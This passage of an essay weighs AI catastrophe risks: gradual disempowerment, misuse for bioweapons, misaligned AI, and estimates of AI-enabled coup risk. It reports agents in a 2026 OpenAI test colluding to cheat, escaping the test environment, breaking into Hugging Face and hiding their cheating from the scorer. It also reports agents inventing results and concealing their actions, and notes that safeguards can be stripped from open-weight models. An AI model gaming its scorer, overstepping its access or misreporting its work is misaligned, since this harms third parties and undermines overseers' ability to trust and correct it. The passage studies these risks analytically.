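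Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups, gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he describes as very rough. He accepts that people would stop earning wages. But he argues that some would still own companies, land and computers, and their AI systems could invest for them. If AI earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. Many people might become powerless, but humanity as a whole would not, so the outcome would be a concentration of power among humans.

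Kulveit answers that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people may not control income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority still works in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say over the revenue and now has almost none. His co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. These examples show that owners can lose their position, but not that owners advised by highly capable AI would lose theirs.

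Davidson expects human customers to decide which cultural products succeed. He thinks people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit objects that this treats people's preferences as given, when whoever produces most of the culture also produces those preferences. A reader of the exchange makes a good point against Kulveit, which is that there may be a limit to how engaging content can get, so a small, well-funded supply of pro-human material might compete with a much larger supply of the opposite.

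Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves gradually lose power. If they had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would warn them in time, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. He adds that a slow problem gives people time to respond. These are strong objections to the claim that every human would lose power, but they are weaker against value drift, because leaders can keep their power and still come to want the wrong things along with everyone else.

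Davidson constructs a story of this kind. In it, AI products flatter their users and play down long-term dangers because users prefer that. People come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on worthless projects, and politicians and executives adopt beliefs that justify their own behaviour. Since the leaders will survive and remain comfortable, they have little selfish reason to stop these changes. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because culture often changes as older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer.

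Another objection accepts the drift but denies that it would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit, notes that the aristocracy's decline in relative power is not generally considered bad, and asks whether a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. It could be, if the AI systems that gained influence used it well. But Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect this by default, since they describe systems that respond less and less to what anyone values.

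### Whose failure is it?

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end in the rule of a few humans. He guesses that a catastrophe in which all humans lose power despite solving alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Kulveit replies that this depends on the meaning of "aligned". Researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and he thinks drift could happen even if every AI met that standard. If "aligned" instead means carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection, then drift shows that the AI was misaligned. Two people could therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether to blame misaligned AI.

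A rule based on power is easier to apply than one based on fault. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition for permanent disempowerment, that humans cannot regain their influence, can serve as that rule. If people could still reverse the drift once they understood it, they remain in control and the failure is a human one. The companion app is an example, since users could delete it or a government could ban it. If people could no longer reverse the drift, power has passed to AI, and the outcome counts as AI succession even though nobody planned or noticed the transfer. A single drift might begin as a human failure and end as a succession. The rule is hardest to apply when people have every legal and practical means to change course but the AI systems around them keep them from wanting to.

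The comparison can depend heavily on whether futures in which humans stay in office but their values drift disastrously are counted under human control or AI succession. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, with numbers invented for illustration. Humans clearly keep control in 60, of which 12 fail through tyranny or misuse. AI clearly takes over in 25, of which 15 fail. The remaining 15 involve this kind of drift. Counting them under human control gives failure rates of 36% for human control (27 of 75) and 60% for AI succession (15 of 25). Counting them under AI succession gives 20% (12 of 60) and 75% (30 of 40).

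| How the 15 drift futures count | Failure rate under human control | Failure rate after AI succession |
|---|---|---|
| As human control | 27 of 75 (36%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| As AI succession | 12 of 60 (20%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Separately | 12 of 60 (20%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

In every row, 42 of the 100 futures fail. But AI succession looks less than twice as dangerous as human control in the first row and almost four times as dangerous in the second.

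Someone deciding whether to hand power to AI needs to know which decision leads to the drift. If keeping humans in office while relying on AI for news, advice and company makes drift likely, then the drift counts against that arrangement, whoever is at fault, and the first row applies. A stricter form of human control that limits the role of AI in politics and culture might avoid some of the drift.

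If drift were rare, its classification would hardly matter. With 2 drift futures instead of 15, counting them on one side or the other would change that side's failure rate by only about three percentage points. Davidson's guess is low partly because it covers only drift with well-aligned AI, so it doesn't clearly support a number as low as 2. He counts drift involving slightly misaligned AI as a misalignment risk.

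## Deliberate misuse of AI

Deliberate misuse of AI, unlike value drift, requires someone who wants the harm. Here it means harm that people do on purpose with AI that works as they intend. Making AI more reliable therefore does nothing to prevent misuse, and may make it easier.

A disaster that an AI causes on its own initiative falls outside this definition. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to find out why a virus spreads slowly, and the agent starts making a faster-spreading one unasked. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* warns of such dangerous initiatives, but says there is no known public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself.

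People can misuse AI to seize power or to cause mass destruction. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate worries in a 2026 essay, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. Someone who uses AI to stage a coup and stay in power does the same kinds of damage as other tyrants. Destructive misuse means using AI to kill people, or wreck what they depend on, on a very large scale. A cult might release an engineered plague, or a government losing a war might use AI-designed weapons to attack its enemy's food and power supplies. Unlike a tyrant, who wants his rule to last, these attackers may have no plan for what follows, so whether the damage is permanent depends largely on how well the survivors cope.

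### When people could not recover

Grey and Segerie call a disaster "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and "existential" only if humanity can never regain its full potential. Most disasters they would call "catastrophic" would not be catastrophic value failures. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. An engineered pandemic that killed 800 million people would, like a tyranny that eventually collapses, do little lasting damage to humanity's future if the survivors rebuilt. This judgement concerns only the far future and doesn't make the deaths matter any less.

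Extinction would be a value failure if nothing of worth followed it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and different circumstances. Evidence that someone could start a pandemic does not show that it would reach every island and polar station. Past plagues are only a partial guide, though, because nobody was spreading them deliberately and able to release a second pathogen where the first had failed.

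People could also survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki ask only whether a viable human future remains possible, and such a future would not require today's institutions or technology. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable. Survivors would know that vaccines and electricity can exist, and ruined cities would hold more refined metal than any early civilization had, though less coal and oil would remain near the surface.

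An attack could do permanent damage with far fewer deaths if it led to emergency rule. Suppose it killed a hundred thousand people, a tiny share of humanity, and a frightened government took emergency powers, used AI to enforce them and never gave them up. That regime would govern everything that came after. Because this would be a tyranny caused by misuse, anyone adding up the risks should count it only once. If a forecaster's figure for tyranny already includes regimes that began after an attack, adding them to the figure for misuse would count them twice.

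### How much AI helps an attacker

The expected number of successful attacks depends on how many people could attempt one, how many of them would, and how often they would succeed.

Successful attacks per year = people able to try × share who try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Until now, the few people able to make a deadly pathogen have mostly had careers, colleagues and a lot to lose. Amodei worries that AI could give their skills to people who have the malice but lack the discipline to learn them. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this might matter. If 30,000 experts could make such a weapon, one in a million of them tried in a given year and one attempt in ten succeeded, the world could expect a successful attack roughly every 330 years. If AI made 300 million people able to make one, the same share tried and only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the world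 could expect an attack about every three years. The share who try might be much smaller. Amodei grants that the work may not appeal to the sort of person who commits a massacre, because it takes months of patience and the weapon may infect its maker and can't be aimed at chosen victims.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices succeed at laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks,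 a difference that chance easily explains.

The AI group did somewhat better on finer measures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. The nine successes therefore do not show that a beginner could do the same work unaided. But the researchers warn against treating their result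 as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools and more practised users may do better.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. Many failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill began with wrong advice from the AI, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can tell how many of the misled participants would have failed anyway. Still, practical skill now looks like a weaker barrier than the trial first suggested, and repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger effect.

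AI companies have to choose safeguards before they have that kind of evidence. In 2025 several of them released models with heightened safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This is a sensible rule, but failing to rule out a danger does not establish that it exists. Amodei goes further, saying that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range for a typical task includes a doubling but falls just short of a tripling.

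Company safeguards can also be removed from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found such models about as capable as the leading ones, and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. She adds that getting information is only a small step toward an attack. An attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it.

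There is less evidence about who would try. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低* that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of banned use that might support work on biological weapons, including help with making a human virus more infectious. The users were all researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. Because malicious and ordinary research can look very similar, these cases do not show that any of the users wanted a weapon. Criminals and state-backed hackers do use AI in cyberattacks, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether this has made attacks larger or more severe overall. Most of these attackers presumably want money or secrets and would gain nothing from causing a pandemic.

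### Whether AI rule would end misuse

Misuse seems to be a risk only under human control, because it requires a person in command of an obedient AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that operators cannot carry out elaborate plans through an AI that does not reliably do what they want. Progress in making AI obey could therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover while increasing the risk of misuse. They do not think this trade-off is inevitable, because an AI that gave weight to everyone's interests, and not only its owner's, could refuse to help a murderer. But they note that a little further training can undo the restraints on today's models, so such a refusal would protect us only as long as nobody with access to the system retrained it.

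After AI succession, a ruling AI could prevent human attacks by disarming everyone. It might run every laboratory and data centre and stop humans from owning AI systems powerful enough for a major attack. The risk of a human-made plague would then fall almost to zero, which is an advantage of succession. But succession would not prevent attacks before the handover, and the most dangerous years may be those when humans command strong AI while defences are still immature. The ruling AI would also need much the same surveillance as the human dictatorship, and humans could not vote to end it. If there were several AI rulers, they might use the same weapons against one another, which would also kill people even though it would not be human misuse.

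Power might also pass only partly to AI. AI systems could run the economy and most governments while a few presidents and companies kept control of strong AI systems of their own. Such a world would face misuse and misaligned AI at the same time. People could misuse even systems that were not fully obedient, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that partial alignment may be enough for a single act of misuse, and a single act with very powerful AI could be catastrophic.

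Misuse could even cause AI succession. If an attack killed every human but left behind power stations, factories and AI systems able to maintain them, those systems would control the future without having sought to. The attack counts as a risk of human control, because human control would have exposed the world to it. The value of the future after the attack would depend on what the AI systems did, as it would after any other succession.

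### Surveillance as a defence

Fear of misuse can threaten freedom even if no attack succeeds. If any of several million people could start a plague, a government can argue that it must watch all of them, and AI would make this affordable. Citizens can demand that their government give up its wartime powers when the war ends, but a threat from unknown individuals has no equivalent end. Soon after an attack, anyone who opposed the new powers would risk looking indifferent to the next attack.

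Some governments have kept emergency powers and others have given them up. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933 remained in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, when war broke out, and kept them for years after the war. It abolished them in 1952, after a judge had criticised their continued use and an election had changed the government. British officials had also been slow to give up a useful power, but courts and voters could still make them do so.

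Defence against misuse need not involve watching everyone. Guerra's team at RAND proposes obstacles at every stage of an attack: control over access to dangerous AI capabilities, screening of DNA and RNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly and identify the culprit. Screening, for example, requires checks on suppliers but no access to private messages. Such checks have been lax. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic material from a dangerous virus. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which won "tempered praise" from experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money.

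Amodei also proposes a general limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his view that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He lists AI mass surveillance among the tools that autocracies could use for oppression. The rule is harder to apply to early detection, because software that searches laboratory orders for signs of weapons work could later search private messages for signs of dissent. Legislators could restrict such software to named materials and facilities, let courts review its use and make the authority to use it expire unless renewed. Even narrow safeguards have drawbacks. Computational biologist David Kainer, quoted in Lianhe Zaobao, warns that excessive restrictions could obstruct beneficial research. AI that refuses every question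 about hacking would also fail the people defending computer networks.

The case for limited safeguards depends on attacks continuing to require skills, equipment or materials that few people can get. Some experts fear that automated laboratories will lower these barriers. If anyone could make a pathogen from common supplies, screening would catch few attackers and the argument for general surveillance would be stronger. Faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air would then be especially valuable, because they limit the damage whoever the attacker is, without surveillance.

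## Misaligned AI and futures empty of value

Misuse requires an AI that does what its user wants, whereas a misaligned AI has aims of its own. If it came to govern the future, it might fill the galaxy with things that matter to nobody in pursuing them, leaving a future empty of value.

In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at achieving its goals) has the sole goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the universe. It turns all matter, including humans, into paperclips. In an interview with Filan (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this example to explain misalignment. Such an AI may understand perfectly well what people want, but it isn't trying to do it.

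Christiano has also given a less exotic example, in which an automated PepsiCo spreads through the universe maximizing something like profit. He offers it in response to people who expect to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He suspects they are thinking of AI as something like a child, and he finds a comparison with companies just as accurate. One can imagine the company's software buying materials, building factories and selling to other software for billions of years after the last customer has died. Christiano grants that this might have some worth in itself, but he doesn't think it obvious that it does. His example is more troubling than the paperclips because nobody would have to choose a silly goal. Profit is a reasonable thing to want from a company while there are people to buy its products.

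### The argument in steps

The fear of an empty future rests on five claims.

1. People will build very powerful AI systems that have aims.
2. Training may give some of these systems aims that nobody intended.
3. Most unintended aims have no moral worth.
4. A system with such an aim could gain decisive power.
5. It would then use most of the resources it controlled to pursue that aim.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), sets out a related argument as a series of premises that end with humans permanently losing power to AI. The claim that most unintended aims are worthless is needed to reach a conclusion about value. The other four claims establish only that humans might lose control, and a civilization that humans do not control could still be very good.

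That claim is also ambiguous. It could be about all the aims a mind could conceivably have, or only about the unintended aims that training would produce. Most conceivable aims, such as counting some object or repeating some pattern, are surely worthless. But the argument depends on the second reading, which is much harder to establish because developers train an AI mostly on things that people have written and then reward it for doing what people ask.

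The claim that powerful AI will have aims is the least controversial of the five, provided "aim" does not mean a conscious wish. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), describes a system's goals roughly as whatever motivates its behaviour or the states it wants to achieve, and favours a modest notion in which talk of goals describes patterns in behaviour. A program that translates one sentence at a time hardly has aims even in this sense. But companies want agents that can carry out long projects and get round obstacles, and a system that does this reliably behaves as if it had an aim.

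### Whether a superintelligence could have bad aims

Dung rejects the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that making paperclips for ever is pointless. He starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are.

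Dung considers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's objection that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a system that surpassed us at every kind of thinking should be able to do that too. The philosopher Peter Railton goes further and suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other, citing evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, AI that became highly intelligent would usually develop moral abilities as well.

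Dung replies that an AI could be good at moral reasoning without being motivated to act morally. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care about their conclusions. If it wanted only paperclips, it would normally keep that goal, because an AI that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them.

People do change their goals after reflection, however, so Dung has to explain why an AI would not. He suggests that a paperclip maximizer's goal may resemble our drives to breathe and eat, which we never reason our way out of. This comparison seems weak, because people have given up religions and political causes they once would have died for, and those look at least as much like final goals as breathing does. His better argument is that in many current AI systems, the process that fixes the goal is separate from the system's own reasoning, which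 may not be true of humans. Even so, his reply works best for an AI with a single clear goal. A system trained on human writing might have many vague and conflicting aims, and reasoning about them could change which ones prevailed.

A different objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Olle Häggström points out that a superintelligence would have to be moral if there are objective moral truths, it could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. These are respectable views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

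Dung grants all three assumptions and still denies the conclusion. A professor might be able to explain exactly why cruelty is wrong but feel no reluctance to be cruel. Philosophers who insist on the link between judgement and motivation accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't making genuine moral judgements when she uses moral words. Likewise, if an AI announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, they would conclude that its announcement was insincere, which Dung observes is not comforting.

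The argument shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee good aims, but not how often training would produce bad ones. Dung finds some support for the independence of goals and ability in reinforcement learning, a method in which developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to score higher. Developers can train a system to do well on almost any score, however pointless. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from any score at all. If systems become broadly competent only when the score resembles human purposes, the range of likely aims is narrower than the paperclip example suggests.

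### How training produces aims nobody intended

Developers can fail in two ways, and which one occurs affects what an AI ends up wanting. One is reward hacking, in which the score is a poor measure of what the developers want and the system learns to get a high score without doing the job. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

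In goal misgeneralization, an AI learns an aim that happened to match the intended one during training, even if the score it was trained on was sound. Suppose an AI is trained on a game in which it must reach a coin, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. It gets full marks whether it learns to find coins or to run to the right. If the designers then move the coin, an AI that learned to run to the right will go past it.

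In 2025 and 2026, failures of both kinds became more serious. OpenAI reports that during a training run in the spring and early summer of 2026, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced some of this behaviour. Agents that were meant to work alone also found ways to message one another. OpenAI believes they had generalized from other training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

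In July 2026 a model from this training took a very difficult test of hacking ability under reduced safeguards. Its agents shared notes on ways to cheat, got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the shared notes and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their private reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

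The agents had spent days attacking another company for a better score that they could not get. Many already had answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. This is a small example of the pattern in Christiano's automated company, where a measure is still pursued after it stops serving its purpose.

These agents were taking a test, and their instructions included trying to pass it, so we can't conclude that they had a lasting desire for high scores. Nor can we infer from the incident what the same model would pursue if nobody gave it a task. The incident does show that a capable system can take a narrow assignment far beyond anything its makers would have approved. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a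 major warning shot and perhaps the last we would get.

Other developers have had similar problems. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 study of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models were aligned.

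### Evidence that models usually behave well

A list of incidents is weak evidence of how often they happen. METR's 44 incidents come from companies whose agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks, most of which presumably end with nothing worse than an ordinary mistake. Even during the July attack, some agents read the shared notes, judged that the others were acting unethically and declined to take part. Others objected to particular tactics. Greenblatt adds that the agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

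The test conditions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure while taking the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also found that its software for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it had not switched on for this test, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reasonably concludes that safeguards had failed and that rogue AI was not about to take over.

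This is good evidence about products that people use today, though the figures are OpenAI's own, and Greenblatt's team agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked. It is weaker evidence about AI succession. If a model behaves well only when people give it the right instructions and watch it, its good behaviour is partly due to them, and after a transfer of power nobody would be in a position to do this. However, the July test doesn't show how a model would behave if left to itself, because its agents had instructions to find and exploit weaknesses in software and worked on problems that may have had no solution.

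Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that stronger security alone will prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. In July, one agent had doubts about attacking a real company and paused, but carried on when another agent told it to. An AI whose aims change this easily is not much like a paperclip maximizer, which would keep the same goal for billions of years. It is uncertain whether more capable systems would have steadier aims, which would be dangerous if the aims were bad and beneficial if they were good.

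### The argument that value is fragile

Even if training gives an AI most of the values its makers hoped for, the future might still lose almost everything of worth, because human values are complex and depend on one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrated this with the example of boredom. An AI that shared every human value except the wish for variety might work out which single experience was best and repeat it forever throughout the universe. Each moment would be delightful, but most of us would regard the result as a terrible waste.

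Other omissions would do comparable damage. An AI that cared about happiness but not truth might give everyone a pleasant illusion, and one that cared about art but not artists could fill the galaxy with museums that nobody visits. The toy model in *Better Futures* illustrates the same idea by multiplying factors together, so that one low factor makes the whole product low. If worthwhile futures need many things to go right together, an AI that gets a few of them wrong would not achieve most of the value.

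This argument depends largely on the assumption that the AI pursues its aims to an extreme. Many people value music far less than their friends do without ruining their lives, because they don't devote every waking hour to the few things they care about most. A missing value becomes disastrous when a powerful agent searches for whatever scores highest and finds an option that is perfect except that it lacks that value. An AI that wanted moderate amounts of many things would leave more room for error. So would several AIs that had to bargain, since one might value what another had overlooked.

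Fragility also differs from total indifference. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might still leave us the Earth, since it holds a tiny share of a galaxy's resources. That would matter enormously to everyone living here, but on a moral view where value grows with the resources put to good use, the future's value would depend on what the AI did with everything else.

Training on human writing might make near misses more common than total failures, as Matthew Barnett expects. He argues that AI systems trained mainly on such writing will absorb human ideas about what is worth having, and that their preferences will resemble ours even where developers fail to align them. He concedes that an AI could learn a concept without acquiring the preference that goes with it, like Dung's indifferent ethics expert. Human writing also contains much greed and cruelty. Still, the paperclip maximizer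 doesn't describe well what current methods produce, and a strange mixture of human concerns seems more likely than a single alien one.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Barnett argues that even an AI with a seemingly pointless goal might lead a life worth living. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that a future is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. This view gives human preferences no special weight, so if AIs are conscious and get what they want, he finds it unclear why a future that belongs to them should be worse than one that belongs to us.

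He imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in every new paperclip. He doesn't think a person's longing for a luxury watch has any more intrinsic moral worth than their desire for paperclips. In both cases, something good happens when a being that can feel satisfaction gets what it wanted, however arbitrary the object. On the utilitarian view that counts satisfied preferences, the AI might not even need to be conscious for this to be good.

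The case depends heavily on whether advanced AI would be conscious. Barnett thinks it probably would. He notes that octopuses and humans are both widely believed to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. He adds that leading scientific theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a machine could do as well. The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that consciousness can arise again in animals with nervous systems under natural selection, whereas AI has no nervous system and doesn't evolve by natural selection. The theories are more relevant, but they are disputed.

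Barnett also doubts that aligned AI would do much better by this standard. He expects people in an aligned future to spend most resources on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AIs would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, and he sees no reason to expect otherwise if the AIs were unaligned. His argument would fail if even a modest share of people used their resources to create good lives simply because they valued such lives.

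He claims that total utilitarians, who often regard the loss of the far future as the main reason to fear AI, have a weaker case for alignment than they suppose. He grants that anyone who cares about the people alive now still has a strong reason to want alignment, because unaligned AI might kill them.

### Being good and wanting good things

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient (a being that others can wrong or benefit, for instance because it can suffer) from whether it wants things that are good. Barnett's argument tends to conflate these two questions. An AI could have either property without the other.

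| | Its aims are worthwhile | Its aims are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a moral patient** | A conscious AI that helps others to flourish | A conscious AI that wants only paperclips |
| **It is not a moral patient** | An unfeeling machine that looks after billions of happy people | An unfeeling machine that wants only paperclips |

Christiano thinks an AI's aims matter much more for the long-run future than its own experiences, because its aims determine what happens to everything it controls. The unfeeling caretaker has no welfare, yet the future it governs could be wonderful. The conscious paperclip maker may enjoy its work, but it will create other minds only if they help to make paperclips. Any happiness in its civilization is a by-product, and Christiano doubts it would amount to much. If contented workers took up one thousandth of the matter and paperclips the rest, very little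 of the possible happiness would exist.

Barnett could answer that the workforce might be vast, and that even a thousandth of a galaxy's matter would support more happy beings than have ever lived. This is true, so the future would not literally be empty, but its value would still be tiny compared with what the same resources could have achieved. The workers could also suffer. If pain were an efficient way to keep them on task, an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to avoid causing it, and the future could be worse than an empty one.

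On the view that satisfying any preference is good in itself, the paperclips have some worth if a moral patient wants them. Value-empty optimization can occur only if the AI is not a moral patient or nobody benefits from getting what they want. Even so, the paperclip maker would waste most of what it controlled, because a galaxy full of beings with easily satisfied wishes would contain far more satisfied preferences than a galaxy that one being had turned into paperclips.

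The distinction also allows for unaligned AI with good aims. Christiano imagines people running a simulation of evolution until it produces a civilization, checking that its members are cooperative, and then handing them the real world. Nobody would have designed these successors to do what humans want, but they might use the future well. He considers such a handover at best a fallback and would rather build AI that does what its operators intend, because humans could then take time to think before making an irreversible choice.

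If AI systems are moral patients, keeping them under control is also a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that it would be extremely difficult to avoid creating dangerous unaligned AI while also giving AI that merits moral consideration the treatment it deserves. A developer who shapes such a system's desires, deceives it in tests and shuts it down when it disobeys may be protecting humanity but also wronging the system. The most obvious way to avoid this conflict is not to create AI that can be wronged, but that requires knowing which systems are moral patients.

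### From a worthless aim to a wasted galaxy

An AI with worthless aims can do little harm if it is weak, and it would need decisive power to bring about a future empty of value. The July incident gives mixed evidence about how close current systems are to that. The agents pooled their discoveries and divided up the work without anyone organizing them, but they also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. OpenAI's security staff shut the activity down after an alert on 19 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face, though another team at the company had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May. Human oversight worked, but late, and agents trying to seize power would have had more reason to hide than these agents, which were trying to pass a test.

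The last step, from having power to using nearly all resources, depends on the scope of the AI's aim, as Bales's example of the AI stock adviser suggests. If an AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips took power but left people free to use the rest of the galaxy, most of the future's value could survive. But if it killed everyone to protect its paperclips, the galaxy might stay empty because nobody was left to fill it, and the loss would be nearly as great as if the AI had used the galaxy's resources itself.

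## How likely each failure is

Permanent tyranny and a galaxy full of paperclips are both possible, but neither has happened, so nobody can estimate their likelihood from past frequency. Most published estimates concern events that are easier to define, such as a coup or the death of a tenth of humanity. Using these estimates to judge the risk of a catastrophic value failure requires further assumptions, which forecasters seldom state.

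### Estimates of tyranny

Tom Davidson has twice put the risk of an AI-enabled coup at about 10%, first in a July 2025 interview published as Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Asked about the next 30 years, he guessed "10% or something", with the United States in mind. Without AI, he thought existing political trends would make the risk around 2%. He gave no figure for the next five years, but he wouldn't rule out a coup that soon if AI quickly took over AI research.

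In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from the following month, he called the 10% figure "very made up" and gave his rough reasoning. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that there will be few effective checks on their executives. He is less sure that anyone would build secret loyalties into AI, or that doing so would work. Two steps with a 40% chance each give 16%, which he treats as close enough to 10%. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, because company executives and heads of state have separate routes to a coup. If each route had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

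The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) earlier estimated the probability of a far more extreme event. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, he put a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. When he repeated the figure on the blog Econlib (2008), he added that anyone whom the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. He was worried less about technology than about people uniting the world under one government to escape other dangers.

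Expert panels have considered milder events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel estimated an 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, or 11% if they took practical precautions.

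These figures are higher than Davidson's and cover a much shorter period, but they use a much broader definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The study's scale puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Their category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen under any government.

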